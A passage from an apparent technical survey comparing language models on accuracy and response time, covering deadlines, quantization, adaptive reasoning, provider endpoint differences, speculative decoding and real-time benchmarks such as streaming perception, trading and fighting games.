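Barazandeh and colleagues tested whether multiplying the share of answers that arrive in time by the average gain of all answers, including late ones, predicts the actual gain per decision. They used 1,200 new decisions in which Claude Haiku 5.5 could only accept or reject a sample. If no answer arrived within 2.1 seconds, the system rejected the sample, so they scored each answer by how much it gained over a rejection. With low-effort reasoning, 45% of answers arrived in time. These gained 0.05 on average, while the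 late ones would have gained 0.25. The actual gain was 0.023 per decision, about a third of the 0.073 that the multiplication predicts. Comparing only similar decisions lowered the prediction to 0.047, still twice the actual gain.

Nearly all the answers that met the deadline involved no reasoning, even though the setting allowed it. The model reasoned longest when its answer was most useful, and the deadline removed those cases. In the Iranian exam study, by contrast, slow answers were more often wrong. Slower answers can therefore be better or worse, and separate averages of time and score can't show which, so a tester has to record both for each answer.

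A busy server makes more answers late without changing the model. In the same study, one graphics card ran Qwen3-8B with a 45-second deadline. With 8 simultaneous requests, 79.2% of the answers that used reasoning were valid and on time. With 56 requests, the share fell to 1.4%, although total throughput tripled. Direct answers, which were seven tokens each, all arrived on time under both loads.

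### Small models under a time limit

A smaller model generates each token faster, so it can write more before a deadline. Sun, Wang and colleagues measured how long models of different sizes took per token on an NVIDIA A800, a data-centre graphics card, and used these times to convert token limits into time limits. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the 7B version (7 billion parameters) was the most accurate under short time limits, but the 14B and 32B versions overtook it as the limits got longer.

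Their results at fixed token limits help explain this. With the quick-answer prompt, the 7B model got 78.2% of school mathematics problems right within 150 tokens, and the 32B model got 57.6% right within 50. The larger model has more than four times as many weights to read for each token. If memory speed limits generation, the larger model takes longer to produce 50 tokens than the smaller model takes to produce 150, yet it scores about 20 points lower.

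The 7B model also wrote about 14% fewer tokens than the 14B model when both could finish. With the step-by-step prompt, it was more accurate than the 14B model even at the same token limit, 48.1% to 39.0% at 150 tokens. With the quick-answer prompt, the 14B model was more accurate, 82.8% to 78.2%, so some of the 7B model's advantage came from the prompt.

These models are old, and the tests were mostly mathematics. The finding that 7B is the best size for tight time limits may not hold for current models or other hardware. The method is still useful because it compares models within the time the user has, instead of letting each one run until it finishes.

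### Reasoning only where it helps

If only some questions benefit from reasoning, a system can answer the rest directly. In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small local models to estimate the probability that their own answers are correct. During training, the model answers questions with known solutions, and the researchers adjust it so that its internal state after an answer predicts whether the answer is correct. In use, the model first answers directly. If the estimated probability is too low, it discards the answer and starts again with reasoning.

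The researchers tested Qwen 3.5 4B on two sets of medical questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, and on BBH, a general reasoning test. The times are averages per question, calculated from token counts and speeds measured on an NVIDIA A40, so they are probably shorter than they would be on a laptop.

| | MedQA | Time | MedMCQA | Time | BBH | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 78.8% | 9.8 s | 63.6% | 7.8 s | 82.2% | 5.7 s |
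| Always reasoning | 86.2% | 81.0 s | 68.6% | 66.4 s | 90.6% | 44.9 s |
| HARISSA | 85.7% | 33.0 s | 68.5% | 38.4 s | 88.7% | 11.7 s |

On MedQA, HARISSA scores best of the three methods when the score deducts between about 0.01 and 0.3 points of accuracy for each second of waiting. Reasoning every time scores best when the deduction is smaller, and answering directly scores best when it is larger.

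The average of 33 seconds combines two different waits. HARISSA took about 10 seconds on 71% of MedQA questions and about 90 seconds on the 29% where it reasoned, including the wait for the discarded answer. A clinician with a one-minute limit would get no answer in time to more than a quarter of questions.

The time saved also depends on the model. Reasoning took Gemma 4 only 1.5 times as long as a direct answer on MedQA, so HARISSA could save little time by skipping it, and across the three tests it was only 1.1 times as fast as reasoning on every question. With a third model, Cogito, HARISSA used reasoning on every MedQA question.

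Sun, Kwon and colleagues tried a simpler policy for agents. It runs each task at the lowest effort, checks the result, and repeats the task at the highest effort only if the first attempt failed. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%, compared with always using the highest effort. Some of the gain comes from the second attempt, which the fixed setting didn't include. The policy also needs a reliable check, such as a program's test suite, and many kinds of work have none.

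They then added the cost of the user's time, valued at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. This raised the policy's saving for GPT-5.6 Terra from 4.8% to 19.5%. Waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost at every setting, so a buyer who compared only prices would have missed most of the difference.

A system without a check can request a direct answer and a reasoned one at the same time, and use the direct one if the reasoned one misses the deadline. When Barazandeh and colleagues replayed their recorded answers this way, this method did slightly better than the best single mode at each deadline, but cost 1.78 times as much as reasoning alone.

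### Quantization

Quantization rounds a model's weights to a small set of values. If a group of weights lies between −0.75 and 0.75, the 16 values that four bits can represent are 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.25. With eight bits, the spacing is about 0.006 and the error is much smaller. Better methods use sample text to adjust the weights so that rounding degrades the model's output less. Some formats also round activations, the intermediate results the model calculates from the weights, which speeds up arithmetic as well as reading from memory.

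In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025) compared number formats for Meta's Llama 3.1 models in more than 500,000 evaluations. The table gives results for the 8B model on one NVIDIA A6000 graphics card, with the time for a single request that produces 1,024 tokens of code.

| Format | General tests | Harder tests | Programming | Long documents | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
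| 16-bit | 74.1 | 27.6 | 67.3 | 82.8 | 24.5 s |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 74.3 | 28.0 | 67.1 | 82.8 | 15.9 s |
| 4-bit weights, 16-bit activations | 73.1 | 26.5 | 67.1 | 81.1 | 9.7 s |

The 4-bit version was two and a half times as fast as the original and lost between 0.2 and 1.7 points of accuracy. Few of the other changes in this section save so much time with so small a loss. Some losses were larger. On three tests of mathematics and science, a 1.5B reasoning model's average fell from 50.0 to 46.8 at 4 bits, while a 32B model's fell only from 76.3 to 75.9. The largest Llama model lost 3.1 points on difficult mathematics in the 8-bit integer format, although its average over the harder tests fell by less than one point.

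Many of the study's other timings compare formats on different hardware. Llama 3.1 70B took 50.7 seconds at 16 bits on two A100 cards and 54.3 seconds at 8 bits on one. The 8-bit version was slower because it had half the hardware, but it still cost less to run.

The speedup from rounding also depends on load. When the A6000 handled many document-search requests at once, the 8B model completed 4.4 requests per second at 16 bits, 6.1 at 8 bits and only 4.1 at 4 bits. Having fewer bytes to read helps less in a batch, as the Bench360 tests also suggested. The timings also used a fixed output length, so they would not include the extra wait if rounding made a reasoning model write more before it answered.

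### The same weights at different providers

Providers that host the same open-weight model may quantize its weights, limit the length of answers or introduce bugs. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index to measure how these differences affect accuracy. It runs the official weights on its own servers, following the developer's instructions, and gives this reference copy and every endpoint the same three tests: 500 tasks that require the model to use tools, 250 questions from a very hard academic exam, and 25 questions about documents totalling around 100,000 tokens. An endpoint's score is its accuracy as a percentage of the reference copy's, averaged over the three tests.

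For gpt-oss-120b, some endpoints scored 22% on the tool tasks, compared with 37% for the reference. Artificial Analysis attributes differences on this test to how providers parse and format the model's requests to tools. An endpoint with only that fault would score about 86 on the index, so a buyer who needs tools should look at the separate results. For GLM-5.2, the endpoints with the tightest output limits scored half as much as the reference or less on the academic exam. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

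Version 1.1 of Artificial Analysis' Endpoint Accuracy Index, released in November, corrected two answer keys and repeated the long-document test 25 times instead of 10, which narrows the margin of error. The *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* also shows that a low number of bits is not by itself a sign of a bad endpoint, because the reference copies of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3 store many of their weights in a 4-bit format.

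The endpoints with the lowest scores generally generated about half as many tokens as the reference, which can make them look fast. Suppose a model needs 2,000 tokens for half of its questions and 10,000 for the rest, and generates 100 per second. Its average end-to-end time is 60 seconds. A provider that stops every answer at 5,000 tokens cuts the average to 35 seconds but never answers the harder half of the questions. Its output speed stays at about 100 tokens per second, so it gains no advantage in a comparison of output speed, but the missing answers don't show up there either.

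Artificial Analysis argues that providers trade accuracy for speed and cost, but its launch announcement gives no speeds, so it does not show that faster endpoints are less accurate. The faults it describes give no strong reason to expect a simple relation between speed and accuracy, because a limit on output shortens the wait, while a mistake in handling tool requests saves no time and may add some if an agent has to try again. A proper test would plot speed against accuracy for many endpoints of the same model, measured in the same week.

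### Speeding up an answer without changing it

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes tokens and a large model checks them. This can save time without reducing accuracy. The exact version accepts or replaces the proposed tokens using a rule that leaves the large model's probabilities unchanged.

Suppose the large model would write "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, while the draft model proposes "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%. Because the draft model proposes "yes" too often, the system accepts only three in four of its "yes" proposals (60 ÷ 80), so it accepts a "yes" in 60% of all cases. It accepts every "no", which accounts for another 20%. In the remaining 20%, it rejects a "yes" and writes "no" instead. The totals are 60% "yes" and 40% "no", the same as for the large model alone.

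The same rule works for any number of possible tokens. If the large model gives a token probability p and the draft model gives it q, the system accepts a proposal of that token with probability p ÷ q, or always if p is at least q. Accepted proposals therefore produce the token with probability min(p, q). After a rejection, the system picks among the tokens that the draft model proposed too rarely, in proportion to the shortfall p − q. The total probability of rejection equals the sum of these shortfalls, so each token receives exactly what it lacks:

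min(p, q) + (p − min(p, q)) = p

In speculative decoding, a poor draft model saves less time but doesn't make the answers worse. Some variants also accept tokens that are merely plausible, which saves more time but no longer guarantees that the answers are as good. Artificial Analysis uses speculative decoding in its reference copy of GLM-5.3 and judges every other endpoint against that copy.

Faster chips also shorten response time without changing the model, if they run it at the same precision. Kurtić and colleagues found that the 16-bit Llama 3.1 70B took 50.7 seconds to generate a 1,024-token answer on two A100 cards and 31.3 seconds on two of the newer H100s. Different chips can round intermediate results slightly differently, which may change individual answers but shouldn't lower accuracy on average.

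Customers of hosted models can pay for faster responses through priority tiers, like OpenAI's, or fast modes. Barazandeh and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5.5 with its accelerated version, which cost twice as much per token. On 160 hard decisions, the standard version made the best choice 88% of the time and the accelerated version 91%. The difference is about five decisions and could easily be due to chance.

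The benefit of paying double for accelerated Opus depends on the deadline. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 without reasoning delivered the most value of the six configurations in the study, because most of standard Opus's answers came too late. With deadlines of 4 seconds or more, accelerated Opus was the best. From 10 seconds, standard Opus came within 0.02 of it on the study's value scale, so a laboratory that can wait that long gains little from the accelerated version.

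## Comparisons of many models on accuracy and response time

Experiments that change one setting show why an answer takes longer, but a buyer has to choose between models that differ in many ways at once. Five evaluations from 2026 each compare between 9 and 304 models and consider time in some form, though not all publish a response time for each model. They also differ on whether to list hosted models and models run on the tester's own machine in the same table.

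### Quick decisions

*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) tested 30 models on decisions that software has to make in large numbers, such as whether a message is phishing or whether a patch fixes a fault. Its main part tested 29 of the models on 78,362 questions in 87 tasks. Every question has a fixed set of options, and the model gives a probability for each option.

The models give probabilities for the answer options in three ways. Closed models such as Claude Opus 5.5 write them out as text. "System-1" models, named after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, automatic judgment, return them in a single pass without writing any text. For most open-weight models, the researchers measured how likely the model was to begin its answer with A, B or C, which also takes one pass. A single-pass model runs prefill but skips decode, which is the slow part of answering.

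| Model | Accuracy | Median response time | Tokens written | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.1% | 2,293 ms | 132 | hosted |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.1% | 2,189 ms | 55 | hosted |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.5% | 6,694 ms | 765 | hosted |
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.4% | 1,446 ms | 37 | hosted |
| Gemma-4-31B | 73.9% | 60 ms | 0 | local |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B (System-1) | 73.0% | 228 ms | 0 | local |
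| Jev (System-1) | 72.6% | 321 ms | 0 | hosted |
| GPT-6 Luna | 71.2% | 1,276 ms | 40 | hosted |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 (System-1) | 70.9% | 304 ms | 0 | hosted |
| OpenAI Decisions API (System-1) | 68.6% | 140 ms | 0 | hosted |

Chen and colleagues emphasize that the best System-1 models are slightly more accurate than GPT-6 Luna, a fast closed model, and take about a quarter of the time or less. But in their own results, Google's Gemma-4-31B, an ordinary open-weight model, is more accurate than every System-1 model in the test and faster than all but one of them, CLM-v0.1-8B, which takes 41 milliseconds but gets only 41.4% of questions right. Eight of the 29 models are on the Pareto frontier, and none of them is a System-1 model.

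Some of Gemma's lead in speed comes from the test conditions. Gemma ran on an idle local server, while Jev's time includes network delay. Vega also ran locally, but with its developers' own code instead of vLLM, the engine that ran Gemma. That code may have slowed Vega down, since Vega took more than twice as long as Qwen3.8-27B, the model of the same size it is based on.

System-1 models give better probabilities than Gemma, as measured by the Brier score. This score adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. Vega scores 0.343, Jev 0.349 and Gemma 0.474. Gemma is overconfident, giving its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of questions. A company that wants to pass doubtful cases to a person may prefer Jev or Vega, because it needs a model whose probabilities show which cases are doubtful.

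A limit on response time changes the ranking considerably. Gemma-4-31B is sixth by accuracy alone. With a median response time limit of one second, it is first, because the five more accurate models each take at least 1.4 seconds. With a limit of two seconds, GPT-6 Sol is first.

If the buyer instead subtracts accuracy points for each second of response time, Claude Opus 5.5 beats Gemma until the penalty exceeds about 3.2 points per second. The penalty in the hospital example is far smaller, at 0.017 points, so Opus is generally the better choice for someone waiting for one decision, if its price is acceptable. It costs about 70 times as much per request as GPT-6 Luna. A program that makes 500 decisions in a row would take 19 minutes with Opus and 30 seconds with Gemma.

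The test also includes one model in two forms. OpenAI's Decisions API runs GPT-6 Luna but returns probabilities directly, which cuts the median response time from 1,276 milliseconds to 140 and accuracy from 71.2% to 68.6%. More than half of the lost accuracy comes from subjective judgments, one of the 13 subject areas, where the score falls from 69.0% to 38.3%, and the faster form loses little in the other 12. The difference in response time is less certain, because the researchers called the Decisions API directly but reached Luna through GitHub Copilot, which may have added delay.

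The ranking compares models at quick settings. Chen and colleagues turned reasoning off wherever they could and used the lowest effort for the five models that always reason, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Allowing Qwen3.8-27B up to 2,048 reasoning tokens raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 75.6%, above both Jev and Gemma-4-31B. Qwen used a few hundred tokens per question on average, which would take several seconds to generate at 100 tokens per second.

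### Long tasks and the real-time mode

*System1-Arena* also tests models on long tasks, in which each action changes what the model faces next. The main comparison covers 127 environments, including online shops, customer service, programming and games. Gemma-4-31B had the highest success rate, 32.9%, followed by Vega with 26.5% and Qwen3.8-27B with 26.2%. GPT-6 Luna reached 22.9% and Jev 17.4%, while the four smallest System-1 models reached at most 3.1%. The researchers did not run Claude Opus 5.5 or the other large closed models on these tasks, so 32.9% is not the best that current models can do.

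Accuracy on single decisions poorly predicts success on the long tasks. Vega, Jev and Qwen3.5-9B all got 67.8% of isolated agent steps right, but completed 26.5%, 17.4% and 5.7% of the long tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate because a wrong action leaves the model in a worse position for the next one. Jev's results also vary greatly between environments. It solved 91% of telecom support cases and 29% of shopping tasks, and won none of its 20 chess games against the weakest setting of the Stockfish program.

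Most of the environments wait for the model. In 14 of them, covering Atari games, the shooting game Doom, driving and a drone, the world keeps moving. The researchers assign each model a fixed delay, its median response time rounded to 10 milliseconds. During each decision, the environment moves forward by

steps = delay ÷ length of one step, rounded to a whole number

and the model's previous action continues. If a step lasts 50 milliseconds, a model with a delay of 320 milliseconds misses 6 steps per decision, and one with a delay of 2.3 seconds misses 46.

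A fixed delay makes the runs repeatable, but it removes the occasional very slow response that could cause the car to crash. It also can't show the benefit of a service with steady response times over one with the same median but a long tail.

The published scores for individual environments cover only Jev. It succeeded in 70% of roundabout drives, 30% of drives through an intersection and none of the motorway drives or drone flights. In Pong it averaged −21, the lowest possible score. Without another model's scores, readers can't tell from these figures whether Jev failed because it was slow or because it chose badly.

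The overall success rates don't settle this either. They cover 127 environments, of which only nine run in real time, because the other five real-time environments have a score but no definition of success. A model that failed all nine because of its response time would lose at most 7 percentage points, so the ranking on long tasks mostly measures the quality of decisions.

### Local agents on one graphics card

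Testers can remove hardware differences by running every model on the same machine. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) did this with an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The agents had 15 tasks using public-transport and city data, such as cleaning a timetable or linking museums to the nearest stop. They could read files, write programs, run them and correct the results. A program then checked the files they produced.

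The table gives the results for eight Qwen models, all stored at about 4 bits per weight. Each model made 75 attempts, five at each task. The times are medians for a whole attempt, including the time the agent's programs took to run.

| Model | Passed | 95% interval | Median time | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 98.7% | 96.0–100 | 79.0 s | 15 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 97.3% | 92.0–100 | 25.7 s | 12 |
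| Qwen 3.6 27B | 96.0% | 88.0–100 | 85.8 s | 13 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 93.3% | 85.3–100 | 23.3 s | 15 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 93.3% | 84.0–100 | 44.5 s | 8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 80.0% | 62.7–93.3 | 42.9 s | 17 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 77.3% | 57.3–93.3 | 30.3 s | 17 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 10.7% | 0–24.0 | 39.6 s | 31 |

The two 35B-A3B models are sparse and use about 3 billion of their 35 billion parameters for each token. They took about a third as long as the 27B models from the same generations. The smaller 2B, 4B and 9B models all took longer than the sparse ones and passed far less often, so their only advantage is that they need less memory. The 2B model kept repeating tool calls without making progress. Including its failed attempts, it took 581 seconds per success, compared with 56 seconds for Qwen 3.8.

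García-Carrasco and colleagues also had the eight models answer in a single response, without tools. The models passed 43.7% of attempts at a median of 12.9 seconds, compared with 80.8% at 40.8 seconds when they could test and correct their work. Adding a short description of the input files raised the single-response pass rate to 55.5% without increasing the median time. Better prompts can therefore improve accuracy when there is no time for an agent to check its work.

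### Whether small accuracy gaps are real

The most accurate local agent passed 74 of its 75 attempts (98.7%), and the runner-up passed 73 (97.3%). Qwen 3.6 27B came third. Each of the three solved 14 of the 15 tasks in all five attempts, so their order depends entirely on how often each passed its one remaining task, which was four, three and two times out of five, respectively.

Attempts at the same task are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a task tends to fail it repeatedly. García-Carrasco and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals by resampling whole tasks. They drew 15 tasks at random from the set 10,000 times, allowing repeats within each draw and keeping all five attempts at each task. They report that intervals that treat every attempt as independent are typically about 1.5 times narrower. A separate test showed no reliable difference between any two of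 the four most accurate Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 models.

This doesn't prove that the models are equally accurate. The interval for Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B extends down to 92.0%, so the model could be several points less accurate than the other. The difference in response time is threefold and appears in both generations. A buyer has to weigh a response that is clearly faster, by 53 seconds, against a possible gap in accuracy.

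At the earlier section's price of $1 per minute, 53 seconds of waiting cost $0.89. If the true accuracy gap is 1.3 points, the slower model is worth using when an error costs more than about $67. If the gap is 5 points, the threshold is $18, and if there is no gap, the slower model is never worth the wait. Testing more tasks would narrow this range much more than repeating the same 15.

Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, found similarly small gaps among nine models on 34 political science tasks, such as identifying the tone or topic of a text. Hilbig scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's positive labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, 0.668, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.660. The best local model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.648, and the hosted DeepSeek V4 Pro scored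 0.647. The interval for the difference between the top two includes zero, and Hilbig concludes that the averages are too close to rank the models reliably.

Smaller gaps can be meaningful in a larger test. *System1-Arena* has 87 tasks of about 500 requests each, so chance in the choice of questions should move a model's accuracy by only about 0.4 points in either direction. Vega's 0.4-point lead over Jev could therefore be luck, but Claude Opus 5.5's 1.0-point lead over GPT-6 Astra probably isn't. Even a real average lead may not apply to a particular buyer's work. On safety and moderation tasks, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.9% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 86.2%.

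### Large evaluations and leaderboards

The evaluations with the most models include the least information about response time. In *ReLE*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 304 models on questions in Chinese about subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. They call response time a "first-class" dimension of the evaluation and measured it end to end, but they don't publish times for individual models. Their main finding on speed is that models of similar size differ considerably, and that some respond up to two or three times faster than others with only a slight loss of quality.

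That result would be useful to buyers if *ReLE* named the models. It is also hard to interpret, because the models don't all answer the same questions. To save money, the system first gives each model 5% of the questions in each category, then adds more in the categories where that model's scores vary most. Unless the average time is corrected for this, a model that gets more mathematics questions will look slower than one that gets more vocabulary questions.

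*ReLE* reports large changes in rank, but response time doesn't cause them. When Fang and colleagues gave more weight to professional knowledge or to reasoning, the average model moved by up to 11.4 places. Gemini 3 Pro fell from first to twelfth under weights labelled "cost-sensitive", which in fact emphasize reasoning, mathematics and agent tasks. The study therefore shows that rankings depend on what a buyer values, but not how valuing speed would change them.

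*OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 commercial models and 12 local ones on 233 agent tasks. The main results give accuracy, tokens and price, but no response times. Time matters only through a limit on each task. The AI judge that marked some of the tasks gave credit to four runs that had timed out, but a second check removed those points.

The token counts cannot replace response times. On text tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol used an average of 313,000 tokens and scored 81.2%, while Claude Opus 5.5 used 119,000 and scored 79.6%. These totals combine the tokens each model read, reused from earlier steps and wrote. Reading is much faster than writing, so the model with the larger total may finish first.

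Benchmarks have included efficiency for years. HELM, a broad 2022 evaluation of language models, reported it along with accuracy and calibration, as Chen and colleagues note. Among current leaderboards, OpenRouter and Google's Android leaderboard list times beside accuracy. Artificial Analysis times services on workloads separate from the questions it uses to score accuracy. *System1-Arena* lists both measures from the same test but ranks by accuracy, so readers must work out how a time limit would change the ranking.

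### Can hosted and local times share a table?

Hosted times include the network and the provider's queue, and local times usually include neither. The studies deal with this difference in four ways.

**Timing every model as a hosted service.** Fang and colleagues tested every model through commercial services, including the 115 open-weight models, which they could have run themselves. This hides differences in hardware, although they argue that it removes them. Each provider chooses its own chips and batch sizes, so a model may look slow only because the researchers picked a slow host. Their method suits developers who will use a hosted service whichever model they choose, but it is little help to those who plan to buy a machine.

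Liu and colleagues instead treat each row as a complete deployment. Their local models ran on one 96 GB graphics card at 16 bits per weight, with room for 32,000 tokens of context. The best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 61.8% on text tasks, compared with 81.2% for the best hosted model. The researchers warn that this gap doesn't measure the models' ability alone, because the context limit can make a long task harder. The same reasoning would apply to response times, which they don't publish. An organization choosing between a subscription and that card should compare the two with all their limits, but someone with a different card can't use the result.

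Hilbig plots F1 against seconds per item for five local models on a MacBook with 32 GB of memory. He excludes the four hosted models because their times also depend on server load, queues and network delay. This is the right choice for comparing the local models. The fastest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about 5 minutes for 500 texts, or 0.6 seconds each. Gemma 4 26B took about 7 minutes, and Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate of the five, took about 29.

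But many readers of that study will be choosing between their laptop and a hosted model, and the wait for a hosted model includes time in the queue and on the network. The hosted times, which are in the text but not the figure, were roughly 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per item. The laptop was therefore faster than the hosted services with one model and about two to four times slower with another. A researcher can also send many requests to a hosted service at once, which helps much less on a laptop, so the time for a single item is a poor guide to which would finish 100,000 texts first.

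Putting ten texts in one prompt made the local models on the laptop between 1.2 and 1.9 times as fast, with little change in average F1. On one task, however, 72% of Gemma 4 26B's answers became unusable. Hilbig's main F1 scores leave out unusable answers, so a plot of speed against F1 would show such a model as fast and accurate even if most of its answers were missing.

**Putting hosted and local times in one table with a note.** *System1-Arena* lists response times in a single column and explains that hosted times include the network and local times come from an idle server. This suits a reader who wants a first overview and will ignore small differences. A rough calculation can show which differences are large enough to trust. The OpenAI Decisions API took 140 milliseconds in total, so the network added at most that much on that route. Adding 140 milliseconds to Gemma-4-31B's 60 gives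 200, still less than Jev's 321. But a queue on a busy server could easily reverse that order. It is much less likely to reverse the order of Gemma and Claude Opus 5.5, which are more than two seconds apart.

Hosted and local response times can appear in the same table if each row names the hardware or provider, the route and the load. The table then compares two ways of getting an answer and doesn't show which model is inherently faster.

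### Why one model is faster than another

A reader can't tell from even a well-labelled table why response times differ, because model size, hardware, load and answer length all change from row to row. In *System1-Arena*, Grok 4.7 took almost three times as long as Claude Opus 5.5, which a reader without the token counts might attribute to a slower server. Dividing the average number of tokens by the median time gives roughly 114 tokens per second for Grok and 58 for Claude. Grok was slower because it wrote almost six times as much, so a shorter answer would help it more than a faster server.

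The same calculation works for the two leading local agents, which shared a graphics card and had no other users. Based on the medians, Qwen 3.5 27B took 5.3 seconds per tool call and Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B took 2.1 seconds. The newer model was therefore about 2.5 times as fast per step, and it needed 12 steps instead of 15. Multiplying the two effects gives the threefold difference in total time.

It is still unclear how much of this comes from the sparse design, because the models also belong to different generations, use different 4-bit formats and may write different amounts at each step. García-Carrasco and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with an advantage for sparse models but don't claim to have isolated it. A buyer with the same card and similar tasks can use the result without knowing the cause, but a buyer with other hardware needs to know it, because a dense model might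 lose less on a machine with faster memory.

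## Tests in which the world moves while the model decides

Most benchmarks pause while the model thinks, so a correct answer earns the same score after a minute as after a second. Others keep the task running, as Chen and colleagues do in 14 of their environments. A slow model then acts on old information or misses its chance, and its score falls without anyone setting a penalty for each second of delay.

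Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, express the difference in two formulas. Suppose a model observes the world at time t and takes Δ seconds to respond. The usual reward depends on the action and on what the model had seen when it started:

usual reward = sum over all decisions of R(action, context at time t)

If the world keeps moving, the reward depends on the state of the world when the action arrives:

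real-time reward = sum over all decisions of R(action, world at time t + Δ)

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the game Snake. A model chose to turn left, which was safe on the board it had seen. It took 824 milliseconds to respond, but the snake moved every 667. By the time the turn took effect, the snake had moved further down the board, and it ran into a deadly obstacle. The first formula would reward this move, while the second penalizes it.

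### Streaming perception

In computer vision, the idea goes back to *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020), although an object-tracking contest used a similar rule in 2017. The paper tests programs that find cars, pedestrians and other objects in street video at 30 images per second. At every new image, the benchmark compares a program's latest finished output with where the objects are in that image.

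An accurate detector scored 38.0 on average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, when the video was paused while it processed each image. When the video kept running, its score fell to 6.2 because it needed 700 milliseconds per image, and 21 new images arrived in that time. A faster detector could keep up at 31 milliseconds per image, but it scored only 6.0 because it made too many mistakes. The best detector without further help took 57 milliseconds per image and scored 12.0.

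The researchers raised this to 17.8, mainly by predicting where each object would be when the result was ready. Because prediction made up for some of the delay, the best choice became a slower setting of the same detector, which took 93 milliseconds.

They also found that a program can do better by waiting before it starts on the next image. Suppose images arrive every 33 milliseconds and the detector takes 60. When it finishes the first image, the newest one is already 27 milliseconds old. If it starts on that image at once, its next result will describe the scene as it was 87 milliseconds earlier. If it waits 6 milliseconds for a fresh image, the result will describe the scene as it was only 60 milliseconds earlier.

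In later work on driving, *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) found that the best balance between speed and accuracy depends on the surrounding scene. *DaDe* (2022) points out that delays vary in use, so a detector built to predict exactly one image ahead can fail when processing takes longer than the time between images. Some robot controllers avoid part of the wait by working out the next movements while the robot carries out the current ones.

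### Trading and Street Fighter

Kang and colleagues built two tests for language models. The first, HFTBench, simulates high-frequency trading by replaying the prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares on 5 August 2024, second by second. Each model starts with $10,000. When the gap between buying and selling prices exceeds 2%, the models decide whether to trade. A simulated exchange ranks them by response time and gives the faster ones better prices. In the second test, models control characters in the fighting game Street Fighter, which keeps running while they decide.

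The researchers used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and varied their speed through quantization. Their method, FPX, mixes 8-bit and 4-bit layers within one model. It first runs each layer at 16 bits and at 4 bits on sample text and compares the outputs:

error of a layer = size of the change in its output ÷ size of its 16-bit output

FPX then switches the layers with the smallest errors to 4 bits and leaves the rest at 8. Switching more layers makes the model faster and less accurate. The table shows a 14B model in the trading test and a 3B model in Street Fighter, where it played against its own 16-bit version.

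| Layers at 4 bits | Trading: response time | Daily yield | Street Fighter: response time | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 801 ms | 23.1% | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 20% | 713 ms | 26.5% | 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 30% | not listed | not listed | 200 ms | 80.0% |
| 40% | 623 ms | 12.9% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% | 558 ms | 0.0% | 178 ms | 12.5% |
| 80% | 503 ms | 0.0% | 153 ms | 0.0% |

In both tests, results improve as response time falls, then drop sharply once the model has lost too much accuracy. Kang and colleagues report gains of up to 80% in win rate and up to 26.52% in daily yield, but these figures are the final results, not the increases. Compared with plain 8-bit models, FPX added 7.5 percentage points to the win rate and 3.4 to the yield. With 40 matches per pairing, the gain in win rate is 32 wins instead of 29, which could easily be chance, though the drop to five wins could not.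 The researchers also chose the best share of 4-bit layers using the same tests, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

The best model differs between the two tasks. In trading, the 14B model did best, with a response time of 713 milliseconds, while the 7B model lost money at every precision listed, including 12.9% in a day at 394 milliseconds. In Street Fighter, the 3B model did best, at about 200 milliseconds. The game accepts only about five actions per second, so responding in under 200 milliseconds brings no benefit and is not worth any loss of accuracy.

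The trading result is weak evidence about real profits. Kang and colleagues note that other traders close such price gaps within milliseconds, so a model that takes 713 milliseconds would act too late in a real market. The yield also depends on the researchers' rule for how prices worsen with delay, and it comes from two shares on a single day. The researchers do at least state their rule, while Xia, You and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Trading*, a survey of trading agents, that only 47 of 80 studies reported how orders were executed.

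### Turn-based and real-time rankings

*Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pits two models against each other in a war game. They command identical armies on a hexagonal map and see only part of it. They can think for as long as they like in the turn-based version, but in the real-time version the battle continues while they think. Nine models appear in the rankings for both versions.

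| Model | Turn-based wins | Real-time wins | Turn-based place among the nine | Real-time place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 100% | 21.0% | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 81.2% | 62.1% | 2 | 3 |
| GLM-4.6 | 71.4% | 75.0% | 3 | 1 |
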